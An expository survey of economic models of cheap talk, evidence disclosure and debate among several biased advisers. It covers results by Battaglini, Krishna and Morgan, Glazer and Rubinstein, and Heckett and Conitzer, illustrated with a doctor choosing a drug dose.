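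But averaging gives the advisers a reason to exaggerate. When the right dose is 0.5 and the second adviser says so, the first can report 0.7 and get 0.6, which is the first adviser's ideal. Battaglini proved that on a single scale, no equilibrium with truthful reports passes this test, whatever the biases. If the biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind passes it. The result also covers advisers who lean the same way, because the doctor can't keep believing the lower report when the higher one is just as likely to be right.

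Battaglini's result rules out perfect revelation, but Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, showed that the doctor can still come close if the scale is long compared with the biases. Their construction divides what she wants to know between the advisers, so that she learns little from either report alone.

Suppose the dose can be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams. The first adviser reports only the units digit of the right dose. The second adds the tens digit to the units digit and reports only the last digit of the sum. If the right dose is 47.3, the first says "7" and the second says "1", since 4 + 7 = 11. The doctor works out that the tens digit must be 4 and prescribes 47.5, the middle of the range from 47 to 48.

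If the first adviser says "8", hoping for a slightly higher dose, the doctor infers a tens digit of 3 and prescribes 38.5. If the first adviser says "6", she prescribes 56.5. Any lie by the first adviser moves the dose by at least 9 milligrams, and any lie by the second moves it by at least 10. An adviser whose ideal is less than 4 milligrams from the right dose, in either direction, is therefore always better off telling the truth. The doctor is then never wrong by more than half a milligram. If she had only one adviser, with a bias of 4 milligrams, her typical error would be about 11.

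If the second adviser reported the tens digit itself, the first could raise the dose by a milligram by saying "8" instead of "7". Adding the digits together prevents this.

Every pair of digits corresponds to some dose, so the advisers can't contradict each other and the doctor never needs an off-path belief. Honest advisers also strictly prefer the truth, so a small enough chance of error doesn't change what they say. When an adviser misreads the data, the dose may be far off, but this happens rarely.

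The scheme needs a scale that is long compared with the advisers' biases. With equal ranges labelled in this way, the largest bias it can handle is one sixteenth of the scale, when each adviser has four possible reports. It therefore can't handle the biases of 0.1 in the earlier example.

It also depends on advisers usually seeing exactly the same number. If each reading is always slightly off, the first adviser might read 46.9 and the second 47.1. They would then report "6" and "1", and the doctor would prescribe 56.5. Advisers whose readings are close to a boundary will start to second-guess each other, and Ambrus and Lu explain that this can stop advisers from reporting honestly even when their readings are far from the boundary. Ambrus and Lu do not know how much two advisers can reveal in one round of talk under this kind of noise.

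They offer two remedies. If the scale is unlimited, the advisers can report to a neutral mediator, who passes their readings to the judge if they are close enough to be compatible. If they aren't, the mediator misleads the judge at random, with possible errors so large that each adviser's expected loss is infinite. Honest readings are always compatible, so this never happens in equilibrium. The other remedy adds a second round of talk and requires stricter conditions on the noise. The first adviser announces where the boundaries should be, placing them so that none can fall between the two advisers' readings. Both advisers then report their digits.

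Ambrus and Lu present the digits as a scheme that a judge could propose, since the digits have no natural meaning. Advisers would be unlikely to come up with such a code on their own.

### Asking each adviser about the other's interest

When a decision already has several parts, the judge can divide the question more naturally. Suppose the doctor must set both a dose and a length of hospital stay, each measured on its own scale. The first adviser works for the drug's maker and wants the dose 0.1 higher but doesn't care about the length of stay. This adviser's bias is (0.1, 0). The second works for the hospital and wants the stay 0.1 longer but doesn't care about the dose, so the bias is (0, 0.1).

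Battaglini's solution is to ask the drug company's adviser only about the length of stay and the hospital's adviser only about the dose. If the hospital's adviser is honest, the dose will be right whatever the drug company's adviser says. Suppose the drug company's adviser misstates the length of stay by *e*. Their loss is then

0.1² + *e*²

The first term is the disappointment of not getting a higher dose, and the adviser can't change it with any report. The second term is smallest when *e* = 0, so the adviser tells the truth. The hospital's adviser reasons the same way about the dose. The doctor learns both numbers, and would even if the biases were 100 instead of 0.1.

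The two advisers answer different questions, so they can't contradict each other. If any dose can go with any length of stay, the doctor never has to interpret a pair of answers that couldn't occur in equilibrium, and a small mistake in one answer causes only a small mistake in the decision. This equilibrium therefore passes the test that the one-dimensional equilibria failed.

It also resists collusion. If each adviser exaggerated the other's number by 0.05, each would lose 0.005 instead of 0.01. But once the hospital's adviser has raised the dose by 0.05, the drug company's adviser can cut their own loss to 0.0025 by telling the truth about the stay. The hospital's adviser has the same incentive, so neither will keep the deal unless they can enforce it. Battaglini proved that with squared losses, truthful reports are the only stable pair under the doctor's rule.

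When an adviser cares about both numbers, the doctor needs to choose her questions more carefully. Suppose the hospital also profits from selling the drug, so its adviser's bias is (0.1, 0.1). The doctor could ask this adviser about the difference between the two numbers, in which the adviser has no stake. But if she works out the dose by adding this difference to the drug company's report on the stay, the drug company's adviser will exaggerate that report because it now affects the dose too.

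The doctor should instead ask each adviser for the quantity the other wants to distort. The drug company's adviser reports the sum of the dose and the length of stay, and the hospital's adviser reports the dose. If the drug company's adviser overstates the sum, only the length of stay changes, and that adviser has no stake in it. If the hospital's adviser overstates the dose, the doctor subtracts a larger number from the sum and shortens the stay by the same amount. The hospital loses as much from the shorter stay as it gains from the higher dose, so its adviser has no reason to lie.

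The method works whenever the two biases don't lie along the same line, but if they point in almost the same direction, small errors can become large ones. Suppose the biases are (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.001). The first adviser would report 100 times the dose plus the length of stay, and the second would report the dose. To find the length of stay, the doctor subtracts 100 times the second report from the first. If the second adviser misreads the dose by 0.01, the doctor's figure for the stay is wrong by 1, which is the whole length of the scale.

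The doctor must also know the direction of each adviser's bias, though not its size. The advisers don't need to know each other's full preferences, but Battaglini notes that they should know these directions too. The doctor therefore benefits if the advisers understand how they disagree.

Battaglini's motivating case is the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. This shows that lobbies divide up the issues, but each side spoke about the issue where it had the most at stake. Battaglini's method would have meant asking car makers about health and environmentalists about jobs.

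Dividing the questions between the advisers loses information if both make errors. The doctor would like to average two readings of the dose and two of the length of stay, but she can trust each adviser on only one question, so she gets one reading of each. Valsecchi reports that Battaglini later found this trade-off between honest answers and pooled evidence unavoidable. When the advisers' readings contain independent errors, the judge can't obtain all the information they have, no matter how many advisers she consults or how many parts the question has.

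### When some combinations are impossible

Ambrus and Takahashi found another limit. Battaglini assumed that every combination of answers describes a possible state, which isn't true of budgets, for example. Suppose a minister must divide 100 million among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than is right, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Using Battaglini's method, the minister asks the left-wing analyst how much the military needs and the right-wing analyst how much education needs, and gives the rest to healthcare.

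The best division might be 60 for education, 30 for the military and 10 for healthcare. If the left-wing analyst says the military needs 50, the two answers add up to 110. The analysts have contradicted each other even though they answered different questions, and the minister again needs a response that deters both from lying.

Ambrus and Takahashi gave a general test for whether such a response exists. On a single scale, the doctor had to avoid two ranges of doses. When the decision has two parts, these ranges become circles. Each circle contains the decisions that would let one debater benefit from lying if the other's report is true. Full revelation is possible unless some pair of reports produces two circles that together cover every available decision. It is always possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between any two states. On a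 scale of length 1, this gives the familiar limit of 1/2.

For larger biases, the result depends on the shape of the set of possible states. Suppose the dose and the length of stay can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible states form a square. With biases of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the doctor could respond to any contradiction by setting both the dose and the length of stay to zero. This would deter both advisers however large their biases were, because neither wants less of anything. She doesn't need such a harsh threat here, because every pair of answers is possible and Battaglini's questions still work.

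Now let the first adviser have a bias of (0.6, 0.6) and the second a tiny bias of (−0.01, 0). When the right dose and length of stay are both zero, the first adviser would prefer any other decision in the square. The only response to a contradiction that could deter that adviser from lying is therefore zero for both. But when the right dose is 0.01 and the right length of stay is zero, the second adviser wants zero for both and can get it by contradicting the first adviser. No response deters both advisers, so full revelation is impossible even though the second is almost unbiased.

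If the possible states instead fill a circle with a radius of 1, there is no corner that both advisers dislike. Full revelation is then possible only if neither bias is larger than 1 or both point in exactly the same direction. Even if the biases are tiny, it requires abrupt punishments when they point in different directions. Suppose one adviser wants a higher dose, the other wants a longer stay, and the right decision is on the lower left edge of the circle. Every other available decision nearby involves a higher dose or a longer stay, so one adviser would welcome it. To deter both, the doctor has to choose something much further away. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that full revelation requires such punishments in any set of states with a smooth edge, unless the biases point in exactly the same direction.

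Jumps are not needed if the judge is content with partial information. Ambrus and Takahashi found that, under mild conditions, there are equilibria without jumps in which the judge learns something useful, as long as the biases don't point in exactly opposite directions. This holds however large the biases are, unlike with a single adviser.

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, studied a model in which the available decisions are limited and the judge is unsure of both the direction and the size of each debater's bias. They proved that whenever full revelation is possible in this model, it is also possible with a rule that punishes small deviations only slightly. This is consistent with the result for the circle, because a scheme that works only for small biases doesn't count as full revelation when the judge can't rule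 out large ones.

Meyer and colleagues call their rule the min rule. In the budget example, a rule of this kind can work as follows. Both analysts report the whole division, and the minister takes the lower figure for education and the lower figure for the military, then gives the rest to healthcare. If the left-wing analyst overstates education's needs, nothing changes. If they understate the military's needs by 1 million, the money goes to healthcare, which doesn't help education and is slightly worse overall. The right-wing analyst has no reason to lie either. An error of 1 million shifts the budget by 1 million at most. But the minister has to believe the lower figure every time, even though the higher one is right just as often if both analysts are equally prone to random errors.

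## Does it matter who speaks first and who may reply?

When both advisers report at once, the doctor can learn the exact dose if their biases are small enough. Krishna and Morgan (2001) prove in *A Model of Expertise* that this no longer holds if the second adviser hears the first before speaking. In their model, both advisers know the state exactly, but no equilibrium reveals it to the decision maker in every case, however small the biases are.

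### Two advisers who lean the same way

If both advisers want a higher dose than the right one and report at the same time, the doctor can keep them honest by believing the lower report. Suppose instead that they report in turn, the right dose is 0.50, and the second adviser hears the first say 0.51. The second adviser can keep the dose at 0.50 by telling the truth or raise it by repeating 0.51, and prefers to raise it. The first adviser expects this, so the first adviser exaggerates.

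The doctor therefore learns only a range, as she did with one adviser. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), gives an example in which one adviser has a bias of 1/40 and the other 1/9.

| Whom the doctor consults | Cutoffs between the ranges | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The less biased adviser | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0083 |
| The more biased adviser | 0.28 | 0.0332 |
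| Both, each unaware of the other | 0.10, 0.28, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| Both in turn, with both influencing her | 0.01, 0.13, 0.34 | 0.0247 |

The last row describes the best equilibrium with three cutoffs in which both advisers' claims matter. It is three times as bad for the doctor as hearing the less biased adviser alone. If the less biased adviser preferred the higher decision near a cutoff, the more biased one would too, and both would claim the higher range. Each cutoff must be low enough to prevent this. With the less biased adviser alone, the cutoffs are already as high as they can be, so adding a second adviser can only lower them. Lower cutoffs hurt the doctor because they lengthen the top range, where the doctor already knows least.

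The doctor can avoid the harm by ignoring the more biased adviser, so at best that adviser adds nothing. The proof covers equilibria in which the doctor never chooses a lower dose when the right dose is higher. The 1999 version also gives an example of an equilibrium that breaks this pattern.

### Two advisers who lean opposite ways

Now suppose the first adviser wants a dose below the right one, while the second wants a dose 0.1 above it. The doctor follows the first adviser unless the second names a dose at least 0.2 higher than the first's, in which case she follows the second.

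If the right dose is 0.5 and the first adviser says so, the second can object only by naming 0.7 or more. The second adviser's ideal is 0.6, which is as far from 0.7 as from 0.5, so the second gains nothing by objecting. If the first adviser says 0.45 instead, the second can name 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6. The first adviser tells the truth because understating the dose would lead to a higher dose than honesty would.

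Near the top of the scale, the doctor cannot raise the dose enough to deter unwarranted objections. If the right dose is 0.85, an objection after an honest report would have to raise the dose to at least 1.05 to be unattractive, but the maximum is 1. If she allows a smaller increase, the second adviser will object even when the first is honest, and if she allows no objection, the first can understate the dose. The same problem arises for any bias, so full revelation is impossible. In this equilibrium, the doctor learns the exact dose when it is below 0.8. Otherwise she learns only that it is above 0.8 and prescribes 0.9.

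Her average loss is then 0.0007. It would be 0.031 with the second adviser alone, and 0.005 if two opposed advisers of equal bias reported at the same time and she ignored contradictions. Krishna and Morgan show that adding an adviser with the opposite leaning helps her whenever the original adviser's bias is less than 1/2. Both advisers also gain.

The first adviser's bias can be any size because the second adviser does the checking, but the second adviser's bias matters a great deal. In another example from the 1999 version, one adviser has a downward bias of 1/2 and the other an upward bias of 1/3. The doctor learns every dose below 1/3 exactly if the adviser with the smaller bias speaks second, but she learns nothing if that adviser speaks first. The second speaker then has a bias of 1/2, and she would need a jump as long as the whole scale to stop that adviser from objecting to honest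 reports.

The 1999 abstract concludes that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". An extremist here is an adviser with a bias of at least 1/2, who would choose the end of the scale over the right dose in every state. When both advisers are extremists, neither can act as a check on the other, and the doctor learns nothing from either one alone or from both together. Krishna and Morgan call this the Crossfire Effect, after an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger.

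### A right of reply

The 2001 abstract leaves out the extremists and adds that, when the advisers' biases are opposed, letting them rebut each other can make full revelation possible. An arrangement with biases of 0.1 shows how a reply can achieve this. The adviser who wants less speaks first and either names a dose below 0.5 or says "high". If the first adviser names a dose, the second may object by naming one at least 0.2 higher, as before. If the first says "high", the second names the dose, and the first may reply with one at least 0.2 lower.

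When the right dose is 0.85, the first adviser says "high" and the second says 0.85. The first adviser would prefer 0.75 but gains nothing by replying, because 0.65 is as far from 0.75 as 0.85 is. If the second adviser exaggerates and says 0.9, the first replies with 0.7, and the second does worse than by being honest. The first adviser also can't gain by falsely saying "high". If the right dose is 0.3, for example, the second adviser names 0.3.

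The reply lets the doctor use downward corrections for high doses and upward corrections for low ones, so she always has room on the scale. This works if the two biases add up to at most 1/2, the same limit as for simultaneous reports.

It is also just as sensitive to mistakes. If the first adviser reads 0.40 and the second reads 0.41, the second wants 0.51 and now prefers 0.60 to 0.40, so the second objects and raises the dose by 0.2. Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that real experts have imperfect information that differs from one expert to another. With such experts, the order of speaking raises different problems.

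### Advisers who want to look competent

*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) considers advisers who have no stake in the decision but want a reputation for good judgement. Suppose each adviser has examined separate evidence that points to drug A or drug B. Everyone knows how often each adviser's evidence points to the right drug. The advisers speak in turn, and others judge them once the right drug is known.

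Such an adviser names whichever drug now seems more likely to be right. Suppose the earlier speakers have made A 80% likely, and the next adviser, who is right 70% of the time, has evidence for B. With this evidence included, A is still 63% likely, so the adviser says "A". An adviser with evidence for A would also say "A", so the doctor learns nothing from the claim. Economists call this herding, and it begins when the favoured drug is more likely to be right than the next adviser's own evidence.

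One old remedy is to let the least expert speak first, before more senior colleagues can intimidate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the Talmud's rule that in capital cases the lesser judges give their opinions first. With two advisers, the doctor does equally well with either order if the drugs start out equally likely to be best. Otherwise, the doctor does at least as well when the more expert adviser speaks first. With four advisers, starting with the least expert can lead to a worse decision than another order would.

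In their example, four advisers are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, and the two drugs are equally likely to be the better choice at the start. If the two weakest advisers both say "A", the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of A. The 74% adviser would then say "A" even with evidence for B, so the doctor learns nothing from that claim. The strongest adviser then says "B", which moves the odds to 5 to 3 in favour of B, and the doctor prescribes it. But if the 74% adviser had evidence for A, the four pieces of evidence together favour A by 5 to 3. The doctor would have made the better choice if the strongest adviser had spoken third, because the 74% adviser would then have had a reason to speak honestly.

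With four advisers, some speaking order always leads to the decision the doctor would make if she saw all the evidence, but with five or more of roughly equal ability, there may be no such order. For example, if five advisers are each right about 70% of the time and the first two say "A", the other three will say "A" too, even if all three have evidence for B. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a committee that makes worse decisions when one member becomes better informed, even if the chair then chooses the best order for the changed committee.

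The doctor can avoid herding by asking everyone at once, provided each drug starts out equally likely to be the right one. If she already favours one, asking the advisers in turn can be better. Suppose she thinks A is 70% likely to be the right drug and consults two advisers, one right 65% of the time and the other 80%. If she asked both at once, the weaker adviser would say "A" regardless of the evidence. But if the stronger adviser speaks first and says "B", the probability of A falls to 37%. The weaker adviser now has a reason to be honest, because evidence for A would raise it to 52% and change her decision.

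### In private or in public

An adviser's reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) compares two arrangements in which two advisers speak in turn. In the open arrangement, outsiders see who recommended what. In the secret one, they see only the decision and, later, whether it was right. Each adviser knows their own ability, but nobody else does.

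Suppose half of all advisers are right 60% of the time and half are right 90% of the time, and drug A starts out 55% likely to be the right choice. The first adviser honestly says "A", which raises the probability to 79%. If the second adviser's evidence favors B, he will still think A is 71% likely if he is right 60% of the time, but only 29% likely if he is right 90% of the time.

When the advice is secret, outsiders give both advisers the same credit or blame for the decision, so both want it to be right. A weak second adviser therefore agrees with the first, while a strong one contradicts them. The doctor can tell that anyone who dissents must be strong, and she switches to drug B. If the advice were public, dissent would suggest ability, so weak advisers would dissent too and the doctor could no longer tell who was strong. Bag and Sharma prove that when advice is public and an honest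 first adviser has recommended the drug that was already favoured, the second adviser's recommendation carries no information.

*Sequential Expert Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2019) and its 2016 version both conclude that secrecy is never worse for the decision maker and is sometimes better. The 2016 version also lets the advisers revise their advice after hearing each other, or state their confidence along with their recommendation. When advice is given in secret, either change can sometimes lead both advisers to reveal everything they know, and the two changes work under exactly the same conditions.

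Other models favour openness. Bag and Sharma contrast their result with that of Visser and Swank (2007), in whose model outsiders never learn whether the decision was right. In that model, a committee that goes ahead with a project looks competent because its members seem to have agreed, so in private they have a reason to suppress their doubts. The case for closed doors therefore depends on outsiders eventually learning whether the advice was good.

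### Two jurors who argue until one gives in

All these models fix the number of turns in advance. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) instead lets two jurors argue for as long as they like. Each juror has a private judgement of the evidence. Both want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but one, the hawk, worries more about wrongful acquittals, and the other, the dove, worries more about wrongful convictions. They take turns proposing a verdict until two proposals in a row agree, and each round takes up their time.

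Suppose the hawk counts a wrongful acquittal as a loss of 1.2 and a wrongful conviction as a loss of 0.8, while the dove does the opposite. Ignoring the cost of time, the hawk wants to convict if guilt is more than 40% likely, and the dove if it is more than 60% likely. If they could pool what they know, they would disagree only when the probability of guilt was between 40% and 60%. But Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues assume that jurors can't sum up a complicated case in a single number, so in the model each juror can only vote and see whether the other holds out.

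The longer a juror holds out, the stronger that juror's evidence must be, because holding out has drawbacks and jurors with strong evidence have more reason to accept them. They are more confident of being right, and they also expect the other juror's evidence to be weak. Jurors with weak evidence therefore concede first.

Suppose the hawk's evidence favours guilt by 4 to 1. If the dove's persistence implies that its evidence favours innocence by at least 2 to 1, guilt may still be twice as likely as innocence, and the hawk carries on. Once the dove's persistence implies a ratio of at least 6 to 1, the odds of guilt are at most 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, and the hawk no longer wants a conviction. In the equilibrium that Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues focus on, the debate has no final round, so a juror can persist long enough to outweigh any evidence the other has. A juror may also give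 in while still thinking the verdict wrong, because the other seems unlikely to concede soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

A juror may even hold out for a verdict they would reject if deciding alone, because conceding ends the debate and another round may reveal more about the other juror's evidence. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call this playing devil's advocate. It occurs when the jurors' biases are small and delay does them little harm.

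In other equilibria, one juror always gives in by a certain round because they expect the other never to give in. These equilibria are less plausible when the jurors are equally patient and only slightly biased. If the first juror holds out instead, the second should conclude that the first has strong evidence, and may then concede.

The effect of polarisation depends on whether a juror always wants to win. Suppose the dove's evidence favours innocence by 3 to 1, and the hawk is about to concede unless its own evidence favours guilt by more than 10 to 1. If the dove holds out, it might win an acquittal when guilt is 77% likely, which it doesn't want. Now suppose the hawk becomes more biased and will concede unless its evidence favours guilt by more than 4 to 1. Guilt is then at most 57% likely if the hawk concedes, and the dove is content with an acquittal, so it can hold out with less fear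 of winning one it doesn't want. Both jurors become more stubborn, so each concession covers a narrower range of evidence. The verdict therefore fits the evidence more closely, and the worst possible errors become smaller in both directions.

If the dove is so biased that winning is always welcome, a tougher hawk makes holding out less likely to succeed, so the dove gives in sooner and wrongful convictions become a greater danger. But if both jurors start out equally biased and their biases grow by the same amount, the worst errors still shrink, both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues see this as an argument for limiting lawyers' power to remove opinionated jurors, as long as the remaining jury is balanced.

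This argument has weaknesses even within the model. The results on errors apply late in a long debate, and they concern how bad a mistaken verdict can be, not how often one occurs. In a short version where the dove gets only one reply, making the hawk more biased increases the danger of wrongful convictions. More biased jurors also hold out longer, so greater accuracy takes more time.

### Shared facts and separate facts

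Krishna and Morgan's results depend on both advisers knowing the same facts. The second adviser can then always tell when the first is lying, but has no information to add. If each adviser knew something the other didn't, even a second adviser who leaned the same way as the first and was more biased might be worth hearing. A disagreement would also no longer prove that somebody had lied.

The results about reputation and juries require each person to have separate evidence. If all the advisers had seen the same evidence, the doctor would lose nothing when later speakers repeated what an honest first speaker had said. Two jurors who had drawn the same conclusions from the trial would learn nothing from each other's persistence.

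Whether the debaters have the same evidence also affects which turn they would choose. D'Agostino and Seidmann studied two advocates who argue in turn. If both are known to have the same evidence, neither ever prefers to go first, and one may prefer to go second. If their evidence differs, an advocate may prefer to go first. The advocate who goes second would often benefit from promising in advance how they will respond, but cannot make that promise binding. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's examples, speaking first has the same effect as a binding promise.

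## What changes when claims can be checked or lying is costly?

In the models so far, the doctor can't check the advisers' claims, and the advisers face no penalty for lying. Suppose instead that each adviser has a trial report that proves which of the two drugs is right. The adviser whose drug is right gains by showing the doctor the report, and the other can't prevent this. The doctor therefore learns the truth even if neither adviser cares about the patient.

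In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a judge needs this kind of competition. They found that a judge who thinks strategically and knows what the parties want may learn everything without it. For a judge who lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### Sceptical and naive judges

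A single adviser can be enough, for the same reason that debaters who could not lie had to prove their quality one after another. Suppose firm A's adviser has data showing the chance that A is the right drug, which is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%, and wants the doctor to be as confident in A as possible. If the adviser shows the data only when the figure is above 60%, the doctor will take silence to mean 30% on average, so an adviser with a figure of 50% does better by showing it. If the threshold drops to 30%, the average falls to 15%, and an adviser with a figure of 20% does better by showing it too. This continues until the doctor takes silence to mean a figure of zero. Economists call this process unravelling.

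Vague evidence doesn't help the adviser either. If the adviser proves only that the figure is at least 40%, the doctor can assume that it is exactly 40%, since an adviser with a higher figure would have proved more.

The doctor has to know which firm pays the adviser. Otherwise, she can't tell whether silence is bad news for A or for B. She also has to think about what the adviser has left out. A naive doctor who hears nothing will stay at 50%, so firm A's adviser will show her only figures above 50%.

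Adding an adviser from firm B who has the same data would help the naive doctor, because that adviser gains by showing every figure below 50%. Either firm A's adviser or firm B's would then always show her the data, so she wouldn't need to be suspicious of either. A second adviser from firm A wouldn't help, because they would withhold the same figures as the first.

Rivals aren't always opposed enough for this to work. If the patient needs no drug, neither firm gains by proving it, and a naive doctor may prescribe one of the two drugs. A sceptical doctor would ask why neither firm had shown that a drug was necessary. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two options and the sources want different ones. Sanesi and Vaccari find that fully verifiable reports then lead the judge to the right decision in every equilibrium.

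### When an adviser may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the doctor to know that the adviser has data. Suppose firm A's adviser has no data half the time and can't prove it when that happens. Silence is then less suspicious, so an adviser with bad data can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no data.

The adviser shows the data when the figure is above some threshold *t*. At the threshold, showing it must leave the doctor exactly as confident as silence would. Half of all advisers are silent because they have no data, and the doctor's best estimate for them is 0.5. A further share of *t*/2 are silent because their figure is below *t*, and it averages *t*/2. So

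*t* = (½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2)

which gives *t* = 0.41. The adviser hides every figure below 41%. If the adviser has data 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 24%.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a rival doesn't make an adviser reveal more of this evidence when advisers lose nothing by showing or hiding it. In the paper's model, each adviser may hold separate evidence and benefits in proportion to the doctor's confidence. Each uses the same threshold for revealing evidence as when alone, whichever way the other leans. The doctor still gains from the second adviser's evidence.

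If evidence is costly to present, adding a second adviser can make the first present less. Suppose firm A's adviser always has data, but preparing it is worthwhile only if it raises the doctor's confidence by at least ten percentage points. When alone, the adviser presents any data that would put the doctor's confidence above 20%. After silence the doctor estimates 10%, so an adviser whose data support 20% gains ten points by speaking, just enough to cover the cost. Now suppose another adviser will also present evidence. If the first adviser's data support 20%, he expects that evidence to move the doctor from 10% towards 20%, perhaps to 14%, even if he stays silent. Speaking would then gain him only six points, so he stays silent.

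Kartik and colleagues find that this effect can leave the judge worse off with two debaters than with one, even if the two have opposite biases. The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money instead. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report death and injury claims. An adviser who risks such a fine hides evidence only if silence leaves the doctor too optimistic. Other people's evidence tends to correct that optimism, which makes hiding less worthwhile, so a second adviser always helps.

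### When the judge can hear only part of the evidence

Even if both advisers have all the evidence, the doctor may not have time to hear it. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a small example of this problem, which can be adapted to the doctor's choice. Five trials have compared the two drugs, and the right drug is the one that most trials favour. Both advisers know all five results, but each can present only trials that favour their own firm's drug, and each wants to win whatever the results. The doctor has time for only two reports. If she had time for three, she could ask firm A's adviser for three favourable ones and prescribe A only if the adviser produced them.

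The five results can turn out in 32 ways. If the doctor hears only firm A's adviser and accepts any two favourable trials, she is wrong in the ten cases where exactly two trials favour A. She does better if she divides the trials into two groups, with trials 1, 2 and 3 in one and trials 4 and 5 in the other, and requires both favourable trials to come from the same group. When at least three trials favour A, two of them always fall in the same group, so the adviser can meet this requirement. When exactly two favour A, the adviser can meet it in four of the ten cases, so the doctor makes four mistakes, the fewest possible with one speaker.

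Letting each adviser present one trial at the same time is slightly worse, with five mistakes on average under the best rule. The best arrangement lets firm B's adviser reply to firm A's and makes only three mistakes:

| Firm A's adviser presents | Firm B's adviser wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
| Trial 2 | Trial 3 or 5 |
| Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
| Trial 4 | Trial 2 or 5 |
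| Trial 5 | Trial 1 or 4 |

Suppose trials 1, 4 and 5 favour A. Firm A's adviser presents trial 5, and firm B's adviser can't give either of the required replies, because trials 1 and 4 also favour A. The doctor has seen only one trial in A's favour, but she can infer from the missing reply that two more favour A. She still makes a mistake if the only trials in A's favour are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5.

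Under this rule, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers, even though all five trials count equally. Neither trial 1 nor trial 3 is a good reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in this example has at least one such pair, where whichever argument comes first wins.

They suspected that people already judge replies in this way, so they surveyed students in Tel Aviv. The students imagined arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with one city where it had improved: Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city was chosen by more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In both cases the most common choice was the city nearest the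 opponent's, although location has no bearing on whether education has improved in most capitals.

Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are necessary. People's answers suggest that they expect a reply to be close to the argument it responds to, but not that this expectation helps listeners find the truth. It could help only if both debaters knew in advance which replies the listener would accept.

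### Turning extra evidence into a better chance of winning

With many more than five pieces of evidence, a judge can use a simpler method. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two opposing economists know the whole record, and each only wants to win the debate. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32.

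The politician has time to check eight examples, so each economist must submit four that support their side. An economist who submits a false example loses at once. Each can easily find four true ones, so the politician seems at first to learn nothing from their submissions.

But an economist with 32 examples has many more sets of four to choose from. The politician can exploit this by favouring sets with some arbitrary feature, such as examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The feature has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with more examples is more likely to find four that have it.

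The politician can apply the same idea more thoroughly by using a single random ranking of every set that either economist might submit, announced before the debate. The economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist's best move is to submit the highest-ranked set they can support, whatever the other does.

The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets of four, and the economist with 8 can make 70. Each of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to rank highest, so the wrong economist wins with probability 70/36,030, or 0.19%. The advantage grows quickly with the number of examples in each set:

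| Examples each economist must submit | Sets available to the economist with 32 | Sets available to the economist with 8 | Chance that the wrong economist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |

If the politician instead checked eight of the 40 increases at random and sided with the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, the answer would be wrong about 2% of the time. The debate makes about a tenth as many mistakes with the same amount of checking, even if neither economist cares about the truth.

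The method measures how many examples each side has, so it identifies the truth only if the side with more examples is right. It is also much less reliable when the numbers are close. If one economist had 22 examples and the other 18, the one with 18 would win 29% of the time.

Heckett and Conitzer generalize this result by proving that, in any situation of this kind, some ranking has an average error of at most the wrong side's share of all the answers available to the two sides.

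If the debaters know each other's evidence, the politician can do even better by "highlighting" a random selection of answers. In the example, each set has a 0.45% chance of being highlighted for a given economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win, and announces the results.

The stronger economist then has about 162 highlighted sets on average, while the weaker one has none 73% of the time and rarely more than one or two. If the weaker economist has one, each of the stronger economist's sets has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. The stronger economist knows which sets the weaker one can submit and chooses a set that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that the politician can pick the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

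If the debaters don't know each other's evidence, no rule can always be this good. Suppose the right side always has at least *m* possible answers and the wrong side at most *n*. The ranking's error is then at most *n*/(*m* + *n*). Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which every rule has an error of at least *n*/(2*m*), so in those cases no other rule can cut the ranking's error by much more than half. With highlighting, the error instead falls faster than any power of *n*/*m* as *m*/*n* grows.

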